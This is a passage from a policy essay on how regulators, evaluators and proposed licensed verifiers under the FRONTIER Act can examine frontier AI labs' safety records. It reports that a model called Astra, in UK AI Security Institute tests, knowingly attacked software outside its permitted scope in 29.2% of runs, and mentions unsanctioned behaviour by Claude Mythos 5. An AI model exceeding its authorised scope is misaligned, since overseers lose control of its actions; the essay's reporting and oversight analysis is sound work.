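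| Assessors at OpenAI | What their contracts provide | Selected models, data, records and staff | Their findings, minus confidential information |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing without a company's agreement | Models, often with their reasoning, during its own tests | Its test results and incidents in its own tests |
| European Commission | Documents and access to models on the EU market, with fines for refusal | What it requests, possibly including source code | Decisions and findings, but not trade secrets |
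| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony, by legal order | Internal records relevant to possible consumer harm | Mainly complaints, settlements and general reports |

The UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation, as private evaluators do, but it is part of a government and does not need their money. Its main advantage is that it runs its own tests and so keeps the transcripts. In its tests on simulated computer networks, Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could also read Astra's reasoning, which showed that the model often recognised the limits of the task and went past them anyway. This behaviour became much less common when the instructions stated the limits more explicitly.

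The institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own testing. Anthropic then said it would study the transcripts. In most of the 2026 cases, outsiders had to ask a company for its records, but here an outsider had recorded the incident.

The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, restrict their sale and impose fines. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no power over an experimental model. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little more than that the Commission is dealing with an incident, as happened with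 OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

The Federal Trade Commission has no special law on AI, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This power suits claims companies make to customers. If a company advertises a product as thoroughly tested, the agency can compare the advertisement with the test records. It is less clear whether the agency could act on a false statement about a research model that no customer has used. The agency normally keeps its files confidential during an investigation, and a case that ends without charges may reveal almost nothing.

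No outsider on this list can both force a company to open its records and freely publish what they contain, but outsiders can help one another. A journalist's article can bring an issue to a regulator's attention, and a regulator can ask for the document that an evaluator had to leave out. Some organisations also have several roles. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Confidentiality agreements limit what METR can pass on, but its staff know what kinds of records exist, which helps a regulator ask for the right ones.

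### Licensed verifiers

Some people want to replace invitations with a legal duty to admit outsiders. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations. These private bodies of technical experts would check whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that advocates for this model.

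Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is not quite true of the Hugging Face breach, but it fits the Anthropic incidents, which nobody noticed for months. They also compare AI with other industries, noting that aircraft makers do not decide alone whether their planes may fly and public companies do not sign off their own accounts. They expect that a legal duty would create steady demand for verifiers, draw expertise out of the laboratories and give insurers a trusted basis for pricing AI risks.

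Licensing verifiers would address several weaknesses seen that autumn. METR could investigate Anthropic's acceleration only because the company invited it, and OpenAI decided how much each assessor needed to see. If the law set minimum access and required a public statement, a company could not avoid an awkward question by leaving it out of the contract. A licensed verifier could also appeal against a redaction it thought was hiding a danger.

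But a verifier also needs a standard to check against. If each developer writes its own framework, a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. By early December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and Transformer reported that the revised version set no binding federal safety standards.

Cost is a serious objection too. Even METR's brief investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of the company's models. A full audit of a frontier laboratory would cost much more and have to be repeated as models changed. The largest developers could afford it, and a law could exempt smaller ones, as Illinois plans to do with its revenue threshold. A shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome, since the laboratories pay very well for the same skills. Freedman and Hadfield think existing evaluators and large audit firms already have much of the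 expertise, but Krell's objection to a team of six suggests they do not yet have enough people.

Verifiers could come to serve the companies they check, a danger known as capture. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, and the licence would not remove this incentive to be lenient. Today's evaluators face a similar pressure, as Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from an industry levy. It could also revoke the licence of a verifier that missed obvious faults.

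Companies can also influence the law. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A company's understanding of the technology can be useful in writing such a bill, but legislators have few independent experts who can tell them which clauses mainly protect the company.

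The objection about leaks is strongest for information that is both dangerous and valuable. A verifier who learns why a model improved so quickly could carry the method to a competitor or fail to protect it from spies. Companies have considered having staff watch evaluators, and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. During OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators' computers never left the building. Such precautions reduce leaks, but constant observation might discourage employees from speaking frankly, and a ban on working for several laboratories at once would worsen the shortage of experts.

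It would also make companies harder to compare, and Freedman and Hadfield consider comparison one of the main reasons to have verifiers. Some comparison is already possible without large redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same assessment of the risks from agents used inside their companies. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A law could build on this by requiring verifiers to publish their conclusions, describe what they left out, and give the full evidence to a regulator with the authority to examine it.
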